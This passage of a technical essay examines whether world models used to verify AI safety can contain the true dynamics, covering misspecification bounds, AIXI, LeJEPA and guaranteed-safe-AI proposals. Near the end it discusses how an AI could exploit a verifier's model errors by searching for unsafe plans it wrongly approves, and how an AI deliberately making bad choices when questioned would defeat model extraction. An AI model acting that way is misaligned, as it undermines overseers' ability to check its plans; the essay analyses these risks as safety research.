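LeWM's quarter-point drop is small enough to be chance. But PLDM gained seven points in its second round, so stopping after one would have missed much of the benefit. Neither model was patched for enough rounds to show where the gains end.

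A levelling-off like LeWM's could mean that the family can't represent grasping correctly, that the planner causes the remaining failures, or that some tasks are too hard in the time allowed. A success rate can't distinguish these explanations, but the pool's recordings of real grasps that missed the cube could. If a retrained model still predicted on those same recordings that the cube would stick to the arm, missing data would be an unlikely cause, and the engineers would suspect the family or the training method. The drop in false grasps that Sommer and Schilling saw with LeWM suggests that much of the original error came from missing data.

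### The price of a slightly wrong family

Ross and Bagnell's bound assumes that someone supplies a good exploration distribution. Without one, even a small misspecification can make learning extremely slow.

A learner faces a tree of choices with 30 levels, where each step goes left or right. One of the 537 million end points gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. With no other information, the learner can only try paths until it finds the right one. In *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) give the learner a family of linear models whose best member predicts every transition probability and every reward in such a tree to within a small error δ. They prove that the learner may still need a number of trial runs proportional to the smallest of three quantities: the number of states, 2 raised to the number of levels,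 and exp(dδ²/16), where d is the number of features the models use.

The proof gives each end point its own list of features, with the lists nearly perpendicular as vectors. For each end point, the family then has a member that predicts about 1 there and nearly 0 everywhere else. When the learner tries a path and receives nothing, it rules out only the member that favoured that end point, because all the others predicted a value within δ of zero. The learner therefore has to search the end points one at a time, as with the codes of the three-digit safe, but there are half a billion of them.

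The result holds even if the learner knows every transition and only the reward is unknown. Almost any random choice of features produces a case where it holds. The tree is less typical, because the learner can't find out whether it is on the right path until the end. A robot reaching for a cube, by contrast, can usually detect whether it is getting closer.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, reduce the problem to a single choice and show how the number of trials needed depends on the accuracy demanded. By their formula, a million actions can each be described by 11,053 features that let a linear model predict every reward to within 0.1, and a learner may still need 500,000 trials on average to find the one action that gives a reward. If the linear model were exact and there were no noise, 11,053 well-chosen trials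 would be enough to work out every reward.

A learner that accepts a larger loss needs far fewer trials. If the best linear model with d features is wrong by at most ε, a modest number of trials is enough to find an action whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε√d of the best. With ten features and an error of 0.01, 49 trials are enough to find an action whose reward is within 0.11 of the best, however many actions there are. The learner chooses these trials in advance so that they measure the effect of every feature. A patching loop instead collects data wherever the optimizer goes, which may leave some features unmeasured for a long time.

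The factor √d appears because the learner has to choose an action, and an optimizer can pick the one where the error is largest. In ordinary prediction, where the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data, errors average out and the factor disappears. For decisions over many steps, Lattimore and colleagues prove that the loss is at most of order ε√d/(1−γ)², provided that the learner can start the system in any state and that linear functions approximate every policy's long-term value to within ε. This bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), just as Ross and Bagnell's grows with the square of H.

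These lower bounds are consistent with the 2012 result, partly because the two use different measures of error. Du and colleagues limit the error in each next-state probability separately, and across half a billion states small errors can add up to a large one. Ross and Bagnell measure the sum of these errors. Du and colleagues note that efficient learning is possible again when this total is small.

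The other difference is ν. The coverage factor is small and the problem is easy if ν comes from a demonstrator who often takes the rewarded path, but if the samples are spread evenly over the end points, the factor is in the hundreds of millions and the bound is useless. Whoever chooses ν therefore has to do the hard part, which is knowing where good policies go.

In *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Li (2025) drops the assumption that any model fits well and studies classes of policies instead of families of models. Each world model has a policy that is best under it, so a family of models yields a class of policies. That class contains an optimal policy if the family contains the true model, and it may contain one even if every model is wrong, as with the tent shapes that peaked in the right place. The learner must find the best policy in the class without assuming anything about the world.

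For ordinary prediction, a single measure of a class's complexity determines whether this can be done with a reasonable amount of data. Li's closest equivalent for sequences of decisions is spanning capacity, the largest number of distinct state-action pairs that the policies in a class can reach at any one step of a deterministic world. With 30 steps and two actions, the capacity is 31 for a class whose policies each depart from a default action in only one state, but it can exceed a billion for the class of all policies. In the worst case, the number of trials needed grows with the capacity, even if the learner can start from any state. If the learner can only run policies from the beginning, low capacity does not always guarantee that a reasonable number of trials is enough.

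Good exploration alone doesn't remove the difficulty. Li proves that no algorithm can learn efficiently in every such problem, even if it can restart the system from a distribution that covers the states well. Ross and Bagnell avoid this obstacle by also requiring a model with low error on the pooled data. Li also notes that realizability is hard to verify in practice, and even mild misspecification can sometimes make a guarantee fail badly.

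Realizability matters especially when the learner can ask an expert how good each action would be. If the expert's policy belongs to the class, the number of questions needed doesn't depend on the spanning capacity. Otherwise, the number can grow at least in proportion to the capacity, even though the expert's answers are just as accurate.

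## Can the family be enlarged until it contains the truth?

The obvious response to a misspecified family is to enlarge it. This worked for the payoff curve, where adding a squared term to the straight lines ended the exploits at once. Engineers can extend the family each time no member fits, or start with one so large that it seems certain to contain the truth.

### The family of all programs

Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, starts with every computer program that makes predictions. Its prior is the distribution of outputs from a universal computer, one that can run any program, fed a series of coin flips. A given 100-bit program comes up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so it has at least that much prior weight. Each extra bit halves the weight, but no program has zero prior weight. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, a program can use the later coin flips as a source of randomness,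 so the family includes worlds that are partly random.

Their loss bound, the logarithm of 1 divided by the prior weight, therefore limits the learner's total excess log loss over the 100-bit program to 100 bits, however long it keeps predicting. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, derives a limit on the number of wrong predictions in worlds without chance. In such a world, the true program gives probability 1 to everything that happens, so the learner's probability for the whole history cannot fall below the program's prior weight, 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Whenever the learner predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most a half, so its probability for the history falls by at least half, which can happen at most 100 times.

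The bound is more reassuring when the program is short. Giving a probability of one in a million to something that then happens adds about 20 bits to the learner's total loss, so a bound of 100 bits would allow this five times. If the shortest accurate program were a 10-megabyte simulator, the bound would be 80 million bits, enough for four million such surprises. The program's length also depends on the programming language, and no general procedure can find the shortest program. The bound also doesn't determine when the last error will occur. Leike notes that the learner's confidence in the correct next bit can approach certainty more slowly than any rate a computer could calculate.

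A second limitation is that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly. Any computable substitute must fall short, because for any program that predicts bits, a slightly longer program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction, so the predictor gets every bit wrong. One computable substitute, the speed prior, also penalizes programs for their running time. Leike reports guarantees for it only in worlds whose probabilities a computer can estimate reasonably quickly, and there the upper bound on its excess loss grows with the logarithm of time instead of staying constant.

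Even the family of all programs leaves out some worlds, although it may come close to them. Suppose a coin's probability of heads is a number that no program can calculate. No program in the family is exactly right, but some use fractions arbitrarily close to that number. The learner's excess loss per toss shrinks towards zero, but its total excess loss grows without limit.

### From predictions to actions

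AIXI, an idealized agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, combines Solomonoff's approach with planning. It weights every program that could describe its environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether it would perform well if the true environment were not among those programs, and answer, "We don't know." The loss bound would still hold, but the known results about AIXI's actions assume realizability. One of these results is that AIXI gets the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn from its prior, which is little more than a restatement of AIXI's definition.

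The loss bound doesn't cover actions the agent never takes, and Leike shows how much that can matter, even when the family contains the truth. Suppose a robot earns a tenth of the maximum reward by staying at its charging station. For every program in the family, we add a twin that makes the same predictions while the robot stays there but predicts zero reward forever if it leaves. We give the twins 99 per cent of the total weight.

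As long as the robot stays, each program and its twin predict the same observations, so the robot never sees evidence that distinguishes them. Leaving has an expected reward of at most 1 per cent of the maximum, which is less than the reward for staying, so the robot never leaves. Each original program keeps at least 1 per cent of its old weight, so the change adds at most 6.6 bits to the loss bound. The robot predicts its life at the charging station extremely well, but its behaviour may be very poor.

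By the on-policy standard, patching has ended for this robot. Leike proves that if the true environment is in the family, a Bayesian agent's estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value. The robot's mistake is pessimistic, like the hospital robot's belief that the footbridge was closed, and no exploit will ever reveal it. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes how counterexamples with badly chosen priors refuted this, and notes that extra exploration can help.

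An agent can explore by Thompson sampling. It draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In the example, about one draw in a hundred would pick an environment without the threat. If that environment offered more reward elsewhere, the robot would leave, find that the threat was empty, and rule out all the twins. Leike proves that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value shrinks to zero in any environment in the family.

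The proof again assumes realizability, and the guarantee has a second weakness. If leaving the station really did destroy the robot, Thompson sampling could still send it out. Every action would then be equally bad, so the agent would count as optimal from that point on. Leike concludes that an agent in a world with such traps must either fall into one or give up this kind of optimality, because any trap might hide a large reward.

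AIXI's own family is also incomplete. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in the family, so the family excludes any world that contains another AIXI.

### Extending the family in stages

Engineers who cannot run every program can start small and add models when the current ones fail. Suppose they don't know how many digits a safe's code has. They try the 10 one-digit codes, then the 100 two-digit codes, and so on. If the code has four digits, it opens after at most 11,109 failures. Patching ends however long the code is, but nobody can say in advance how many patches it will take. After 11,110 failures, the engineers know only that the code is longer than four digits.

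With noisy data, no observation rules out a whole family of models, so the engineers have to decide when to extend it by checking whether a richer family predicts new data better. They also have to guess what to add. In the delayed helicopter test, adding a thousand functions of the current state would not have made up for the missing control input.

Sometimes no stage contains the truth. Suppose a machine's output rises steadily as an operator pulls a lever, then abruptly levels off when the lever hits its stop. No polynomial has a corner like this, although polynomials of higher degree can come closer to it. Patching may then never strictly end, but it can end to within a tolerance if the true dynamics are smooth enough.

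Suppose the state and action together consist of d numbers between 0 and 1, and that changing these numbers by at most 0.1 changes each part of the next state by at most 0.1. This is an example of a Lipschitz condition, a limit on how much outcomes can change as the state and action change. The engineers divide the range of each number into ten equal parts, which gives 10ᵈ regions. When the model's prediction for a step is off by more than 0.1, they record the real outcome and use it as the model's prediction for the whole region.

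Every prediction in that region is then correct to within 0.1, so no region can cause a second failure of that size. Patching therefore ends after at most 10ᵈ patches, however strong the optimizer is. The finished model still isn't the true one, because its predictions jump at the borders between regions. The table gives the number of regions for two tolerances.

| Numbers describing state and action | Tolerance 0.1 | Tolerance 0.01 |
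|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 21 | 10²¹ | 10⁴² |

The state of Ross and Bagnell's helicopter alone has 21 numbers, and filling the corresponding 10²¹ regions at one patch per second would take about 32 trillion years. In spaces of this kind, the dimensions of states and actions add up, as *Adaptive Discretization for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains, so the helicopter's four controls raise the count to 10²⁵. The second column also matters for planning because one-step errors accumulate. Under the same smoothness condition, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 after ten steps requires one-step errors of at most 0.01.

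Bounds for reinforcement learning worsen similarly with dimension. *Zooming for Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2020) cites a result by Ortner and Ryabko in which a learner's total loss relative to the best policy grows as K to the power (2d+1)/(2d+2), where K measures its experience and d is the dimension. By that formula, halving the average loss takes 64 times as much experience in 2 dimensions and about 18 trillion times as much in 21 dimensions.

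An optimizer may not need accurate predictions in every region. *Provably adaptive reinforcement learning in metric spaces* (2020) proves guarantees that depend on the size of the near-optimal part of the space, which can be far smaller than the whole. If the good plans for a 21-dimensional robot differ in only two dimensions, the number of regions that matter may be closer to 100 than to 10²¹. A verifier that accepts plans from anyone can't count on this reduction, since the plans may lead to any region.

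### When a small change has a large effect

The smoothness condition often fails where robots touch things. A gripper that closes a millimetre too far to the left may miss the cube. If outcomes can change a thousand times as fast as the inputs, the regions must be a thousand times narrower. Covering two dimensions then takes 100 million regions instead of 100.

An abrupt jump can prevent patching from ever ending. Suppose a robot earns more the closer it pushes a block to the edge of a table. The edge is 0.7 metres away, but the engineers know only that it is between 0 and 1 metre away. Their model always places the edge halfway between the farthest point where a block has stayed on and the nearest point where one has fallen off, and the robot pushes the next block that far. The first block stops safely at 0.5 metres and the second falls at 0.75. The estimates approach 0.7, but about half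 are slightly too large, so blocks keep falling forever.

This problem is realizable, because the family includes every possible position of the edge. The elimination argument doesn't apply because the family is infinite, and an arbitrarily small error in the estimate still makes a block fall. A safety margin solves the problem. If the robot always stops 0.01 metres short of the estimated edge, at most five blocks fall.

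### What structure saves

Knowing something about the dynamics can greatly reduce the region count. If a helicopter's flight over level ground doesn't depend on its horizontal position or heading, three of its 21 state variables no longer matter, and the count for its state falls from 10²¹ to 10¹⁸. A finite symmetry helps much less. If the dynamics look the same under eight rotations and reflections, the count falls by a factor of about eight. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) proves both kinds of gain, a lower dimension in the exponent and a larger effective number of samples. *Reinforcement Learning Using known Invariances* (2025) extends such results to reinforcement learning when both the rewards and the dynamics have the symmetry.

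Measurements of the finite case are still rough. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tests the prediction that doubling the number of symmetries built into a network halves the data it needs. On a controlled task, doubling them cut the data needed by a factor of about 2.4 relative to an unconstrained network, but the uncertainty range included no saving once it accounted for variation between symmetry groups. There was clearer evidence that building in the wrong symmetry did harm.

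Locality can reduce the number of regions far more. If each of the 21 state variables depends on only three others, the engineers can keep a separate table of 1,000 regions for each variable, or 21,000 in total. Known physics can help even more. If the equations of motion are known except for ten constants that enter linearly, ten well-chosen, noiseless measurements are enough to determine them, however many dimensions the state has.

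But each of these savings depends on an assumption that may be false. A strip of rubber on the table breaks the symmetry between positions, and a power cut that stops every machine in a warehouse breaks locality. The model family is then misspecified again, and the remaining errors are in the cases the engineers assumed away. Weaker assumptions are more likely to be true, but they leave more regions to fill with data. Enlarging the family therefore replaces some modelling error with estimation error, which data can remove in principle, but perhaps not in a practical amount of time.

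### Networks that could represent the truth

Neural networks may not avoid this trade-off. A wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded space as closely as desired, but training may not find the weights that do so.

Networks can also learn some kinds of structure instead of having it built in. *How DNNs break the Curse of Dimensionality* (2024) studies functions made of two simpler steps, where the first reduces many inputs to a few numbers and the second works on those. For example, if an outcome depends on 21 coordinates only through their distance from a centre, a deep network could learn to compute the squared distance, which is a smooth function, and then how the outcome depends on that number. The structure still has to exist in the world, and the bound on the network's error assumes that training has reached a low error on the data.

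Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, state conditions under which training would recover the true variables behind a stream of images. In their setting, hidden variables such as position and velocity generate the images through an unknown process. LeJEPA trains a network, called an encoder, to turn each image into a list of numbers. It rewards the encoder for giving related images, such as successive frames of a video, similar lists. It also pushes the lists towards a normal distribution, since otherwise the encoder could score perfectly by giving every image the same list. The theorem assumes that:

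- the hidden variables are independent of one another and normally distributed, and their distribution doesn't change over time;
- each variable's next value is a fixed fraction ρ of its current value plus independent normal noise, with the same ρ for every variable;
- the encoder produces exactly as many numbers as there are hidden variables;
- training finds the best possible encoder, as measured on the full distribution of images and not on a finite sample.

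Under these conditions, the encoder's numbers are the true variables up to a rotation or reflection. The best encoder doesn't distort the variables, because any distortion makes the encodings of successive images less similar. If ρ is 0.9, the correlation from one image to the next is 0.9 for an undistorted variable, 0.81 for its purely quadratic distortions and 0.73 for its purely cubic ones. Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent variables, an unchanging distribution and additive noise, only those with normally distributed variables have this guarantee.

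If training stops slightly short of the best score, the error is small but can be much larger than the shortfall. The main term in the error bound is the shortfall divided by 2ρ(1−ρ), so at ρ = 0.99 it is about 50 times the shortfall. The theorem doesn't cover how much data or training is needed to get close. In the experiments, recovery appeared abruptly after a few hundred to a few thousand steps with little progress.

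Training can fail to find a solution that a network is able to represent. Klindt and colleagues matched their encoder's design to the process that scrambled the hidden variables, so that the encoder could represent the solution. With up to 2,048 hidden variables, the encoder's outputs explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variation in those variables. With 4,096, the figure fell to 66 per cent, although the family still contained the solution. Training on 1,024 examples at a time instead of 256 raised it to 99.94 per cent.

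They also tested encoders of the wrong size. In a world with eight hidden variables, an encoder with fewer than eight outputs kept as many dimensions of the world as it had outputs and lost the rest. A measure of how many dimensions the outputs used equaled the number of outputs up to eight and was lower than that number beyond eight. Engineers could use this gap to decide when to stop adding outputs, at least in worlds like those in the experiments.

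Recovering the variables is only part of fitting a world model, because engineers must also learn how actions change them. LeWM, one of the two world models that Sommer and Schilling patched, extends the LeJEPA recipe to actions, but the theorem covers only the state. Because of the rotation, each learned number may also still be a mixture of several true variables, as *DSReg* (2026), a follow-up, points out. Klindt and colleagues prove that a planner whose costs are the same under any rotation would still choose the same plan as in the true variables. But a verifier checking a specification about one variable, such as the distance between a hand and a box, needs a separate step to extract that variable from the mixture.

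Their robot experiment exposes a difficulty for the patching loop. They trained encoders on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the joint angles came from the random process in the theorem, with ρ at 0.9 or above, the encoder recovered about 95 per cent of the variation in the angles. When the images came from the arm carrying out a learned policy, a linear function of the true angles never explained more than half of the variation in the encoder's output. The policy's data broke several conditions at once, including normality and the equal ρ for both joints, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered most.

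Klindt and colleagues recommend training on exploration that resembles a random walk. The patching loop instead adds recordings of a policy pursuing a goal. These data are the most likely to expose an exploit, but they can break the conditions for recovering the true variables. Drawing half of each round's data from broad exploration, as Ross and Bagnell do, would reduce this conflict but not remove it.

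## Which case describes world models used to verify safety in the open world?

Engineers may be able to write down a family of models that contains the true dynamics of a two-jointed arm. A verifier for advanced AI would need a world model that covers much more, because the AI's actions may affect people, markets and other machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design for such verification. It defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one that comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which may prove that harm never happens or put an upper limit on its probability.

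Any such guarantee is only as good as the world model, as the G1's teleporting box showed. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. They sort world models into six levels by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column of the table adds ways the truth could still fall outside the family.

| Level | World model | How it could be misspecified |
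|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data and design | Nobody has stated a family to check |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The network cannot represent the dynamics |
| 2 | A learned distribution over causal models, tested against models that scientists have proposed | No causal model in the distribution is right |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts share a false assumption |
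| 4 | Simplified models with a proof that they respect the laws of physics | The system leaves the range where the proof applies |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | It cannot be, since it assumes nothing |

Level 5 avoids misspecification, but few useful specifications hold in every possible world. At this level, a verifier could prove that a controller never orders two valves to open at once, but not that a tank never overflows, because in some possible world the tank has a second inlet pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues allow one system to mix levels, with a strict model for its sensors and a looser one for the people around it.

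They doubt that engineers can always build by hand an accurate enough model of systems as complex as human users, the world economy or an ecosystem, so they suggest learning one. They acknowledge that learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations, but write that Bayesian induction solves this problem in theory. The examples of the coin and the two lifts showed that it does so only if the family contains the truth or something close enough to it.

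### A model inside the world it describes

Demski and Garrabrant argue that no family of models an AI or a verifier could hold would contain the whole truth, because the computer that runs the model is part of the world. A fully detailed model of the world would have to include every detail of that computer, so it would be at least as big as the computer. A computer with N bits of memory has 2ᴺ possible states, and a world that contains the computer and one other bit has twice as many, so the computer can't have a separate state for each state of the world.

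This rules out a complete record of the world's state but still allows a complete statement of its laws. The rules of Go fit on a page, even though no computer could list every game. Demski and Garrabrant concede that an agent smaller than the world might know the true physics and starting conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly. The family would then contain the truth, and the errors would come from the calculation, as they did with KataGo.

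Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, formalize this picture. They treat an agent as a small program running inside an unbounded computation, such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white depending on their eight neighbours. The rest of the computation is the agent's environment, which has infinitely many states and which the agent can only partly observe. They prove that the agent's capacity limits it however large it is, and argue that an agent that stops learning falls short of its best. But they measure success by "interactivity", which rewards behaviour that keeps growing more complex while staying predictable to the agent. A verifier with one fixed specification doesn't need such behaviour, so the result doesn't show that its patching must continue forever.

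Their title refers to a hypothesis by Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes. It holds that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, and can neither perceive the whole state nor represent the best action for every state. Javed and Sutton argue that more computing power also makes the world more complex, so faster computers need not close the gap. Better sensors reveal more detail, and other people use the same power to run more complex agents, which a model then has to simulate. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* also includes a counterargument. As larger models have to solve more tasks, fewer functions can solve them all. This would help identify the true model from data if the model family contained it, but it wouldn't add the true model to a family that lacks it.

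### When the world reacts to the model

Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping the route of a road that is still under construction. The construction crew will see the map and, whatever route it shows, deliberately build the road somewhere else. Adding more maps to the family of possible maps doesn't help, because the crew can make any of them wrong.

A forecast can still be accurate when people react to it, since most of them aren't trying to defeat it. Suppose an app forecasts how long it takes to drive through a tunnel, and a longer forecast sends more drivers another way. If the app forecasts t minutes, the real time is 100 − 1.5t, so a forecast of 40 minutes comes true. But engineers who don't know about the reaction, and who use each day's real time as the next day's forecast, will miss the accurate forecast. If they start with a forecast of 41, the real times on the first three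 days are 38.5, 42.25 and about 36.6 minutes, and each error is one and a half times as large as the last.

Engineers who include the forecast as an input could work out the formula from any two of these days and announce 40 minutes. So people's reactions make a model family misspecified only if the family omits them or describes them wrongly. It is hard to know how people will react to something they haven't yet seen.

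The economist Robert Lucas made this point, now known as the Lucas critique, in 1976 about the models that governments used to choose policies. These models relied on relationships in past data, such as the one between inflation and unemployment. People had acted on the policies they expected, so a new policy could change the relationship that had seemed to justify it. Collecting more data under the old policy doesn't solve this problem. Economists responded by modelling people's aims and expectations, which may be more stable than their behaviour, but that stability is also an assumption.

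Dalrymple and colleagues use autonomous vehicles to illustrate a weakness of testing. If a vehicle drives a million miles without a safety driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably low. But once human drivers get used to such vehicles, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the record would then no longer apply. A world model fitted to the same million miles would have the same weakness.

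Other AI systems may be harder to model than drivers. If two systems each try to predict the other by running the other's program, neither finishes, because each prediction contains another prediction. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mathematical solution in which the systems randomize where they would otherwise reach a paradox, but it requires unlimited computing power.

### Things the family never described

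New technology can introduce things for which the model has no variable. Suppose a hospital's model tracks robots, patients and lifts. If delivery drones start flying through the corridors, no setting of the model's existing parameters describes them. The engineers can add drones to the model after the first collision. But as with the safe whose code could have any length, they can't tell how many such additions they will need.

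AI may speed this up. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and write that we should assume conditions will shift away from those in the test data. They also use this as an argument for world models over testing. A world model can apply to untested situations if it gets the underlying mechanisms right, but it has no advantage over testing if the new situation involves a mechanism that the family lacks.

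### How far known physics helps

One reply to the case for misspecification is that scientists already know the relevant laws. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best theories of physics are completely accurate in certain domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay within those domains. Steve Omohundro, one of their co-authors, defends this view in an online discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary experience. The two theories hold for energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts, while a chemical bond involves fewer than ten.

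If this is right, a family that contains the true laws exists and has only one member, but calculating with those laws is hard. Another participant in the discussion, who agrees with Omohundro about the laws, notes that supercomputers can simulate only about two protons or neutrons from first principles, while a single oxygen nucleus has 16. Engineers therefore use simpler models of fluids, metals and circuits. A critic in the same discussion argues that people find these models largely through experiments, not by deriving them from the underlying laws. If so, the simpler models form a new family, which may be misspecified even though the underlying laws are correct.

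A verifier also needs to know the starting state. Suppose an error in a ball's measured position doubles with every bounce. Predicting its position to within a millimetre after 30 bounces then requires measuring its starting position to within about a picometre, roughly a hundredth of the width of an atom.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) shows how far biology is from such a model. One of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes of the life of a specially simplified cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them more complex. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes. Better technology will change these numbers, but for now a verifier that must predict what a person's body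 or mind will do has to use an approximation.

### How much of the world a specification needs

A second reply is that the world model doesn't need to be complete. Dalrymple and colleagues write that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and where the system will operate. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise describes a world model as capturing only the properties relevant to its purpose.

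The dispute over DNA synthesizers shows the strength and the limits of this reply. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. A critic commenting on the post objects that the proposal was narrower. A machine that provably can't make listed pathogens only needs to compare sequences with the list, which requires no biology. The model is exact enough for that specification. But a harmful sequence that isn't on the list would pass, and an optimizer looking for harmful sequences would find the unlisted ones.

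Dalrymple and colleagues also propose the broader check that Dickson criticizes. In one of their examples, an AI verifies that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit, using a world model that relates molecular structures to disease. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, compares the knowledge this kind of proposal requires to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

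A short specification can also depend on many things it doesn't mention. Suppose a delivery robot must never hit anyone, and its model includes only its speed and its distance from people. The robot stops within one metre on a dry floor and within three on a wet one. Neither the specification nor the model includes water, so plans that end in collisions on a wet floor will pass a check against the model. A small model can be exactly right only if nothing it leaves out affects what it includes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a robust version of a specification such as "never give harmful advice" would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on diverse facts about the world.

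### What a small chance of error adds up to

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, and that a verifier can take this into account. They give a simple formula. Suppose a verifier proves that a policy is safe for n steps according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in reality with probability at least

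(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 0.0001 and n is 10,000, this comes to 0.37, so a model that is right 99.99 per cent of the time guarantees only a 37 per cent chance of safety over 10,000 steps. The true chance may be much higher, because many errors do no harm. To guarantee a 99 per cent chance, ε would have to be about one in a million, and showing that with 95 per cent confidence would take roughly three million error-free trials.

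The formula also requires the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier error, to stay below ε. Suppose an inspector visits a factory once every 10,000 steps, at a random time, and the factory's model doesn't include inspectors. The chance of an error at any particular step is 1 in 10,000, but an error is certain within those 10,000 steps, so the guaranteed chance of safety is zero instead of 37 per cent.

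Searching for good plans can weaken the guarantee by raising ε. Suppose the model is wrong in 1 of every 10,000 steps of ordinary operation, but the optimizer chooses a policy that visits the faulty states 100 times as often. For that policy ε is 0.01, and the guarantee falls to 37 per cent after 100 steps and practically zero after 10,000.

A verifier can have this effect without an optimizer. Suppose an AI submits a million plans, of which only 100 are safe. The verifier approves all the safe ones and, because its model is wrong, 1 in 10,000 of the unsafe ones. It approves about 200 plans, and about half of them are unsafe. ε remains valid after a search only if it limits the error in every state the search could choose. Exact rules can sometimes provide such a limit, but a record of ordinary operation can't.

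Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited time and watching for signs that the model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. With the original ε, the guarantee for a period of 100 steps is 99 per cent. For a hundred consecutive periods, it falls back to 37 per cent unless the monitor catches errors before they do harm. Monitoring therefore helps most when failures develop slowly and there is a safe way to stop.

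### What a dangerous AI would have to know

Another reply, from Dalrymple and colleagues, is that in many of the most worrying scenarios, an AI carries out complicated plans with high reliability. They infer that if AI can be that dangerous, it must be possible to build accurate enough world models.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a result that supports part of this inference. The result applies to an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, and whose chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's choices alone are enough to work out the probabilities that govern its environment.

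The method is to offer the agent a choice between two goals. To find out how often a gripper slips, we could ask the agent to bring about either at most k slips in the next 100 grasps or more than k, and to show which it has chosen by its first move. A competent agent chooses the likelier goal. If the gripper slips 10 per cent of the time, the choice switches when k is close to 10. For an event with true probability P, the error in the resulting estimate is at most

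√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the limit on the error is about 7 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50 per cent. For an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the limit is about 15 in 10,000, so the estimate could be anywhere from zero to 16 times the true rate. To guarantee that the error is no more than half the true rate, the agent would have to be competent at goals with about 89,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent need not learn such rare events, but these may be the events that matter most to a verifier.

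The theorem also assumes a finite environment that the agent can fully observe, with fixed probabilities and every state reachable from every other. The last condition rules out permanent harm, since the agent could always return to where it started. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of their environment. It still assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities and no irreversible steps.

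Even where the theorem applies, the accurate model is inside the AI, and the verifier doesn't have it. Richens and colleagues hope that people will extract such models and use them for safety, and they note that the extracted models would become more accurate as AI becomes more capable. But extraction relies on the AI doing its best to achieve the goals people give it. An AI that deliberately made bad choices when questioned would give a false picture of its environment.

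A dangerous AI may also need to know less than a verifier does, because it needs only one way to cause harm, while the verifier has to know about all of them. The AI can correct its plan as it goes, like the planner in Zhang and Li's maze test, while a verifier may have to approve the whole plan in advance. And a plan can do great harm even if it fails. The reply is strongest against the fear of long, intricate plans that always work. Richens and colleagues argue that where nobody can feasibly learn a model, nothing guarantees that an AI will succeed at long tasks either.

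### Assumptions behind other safety methods

The most general reply is that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world that could be false. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so others can examine them. They add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, presumably nobody can ensure it any other way.

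This is persuasive about guarantees, but people often reduce risks without guaranteeing anything. Doctors vaccinated against smallpox long before anyone could model the virus. Methods also differ in how many assumptions they require. A switch that cuts a robot's power depends on far fewer facts than a proof that the robot's work will benefit the economy.

Dalrymple and colleagues' example of bridges supports a more modest claim, that misspecified models can still make structures much safer. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. After engineers developed a deeper theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade, even though no engineer's model includes every crack and gust of wind. The comparison is weaker for AI, because an AI can search for the situations where a world model most underestimates the danger, whereas wind loads don't depend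 on the errors in an engineer's model.

### Software, power grids and societies

Whether the family contains the truth depends heavily on what the specification is about. The table compares three kinds of system.

| System | What engineers can know exactly | What the model may leave out | Which case fits better |
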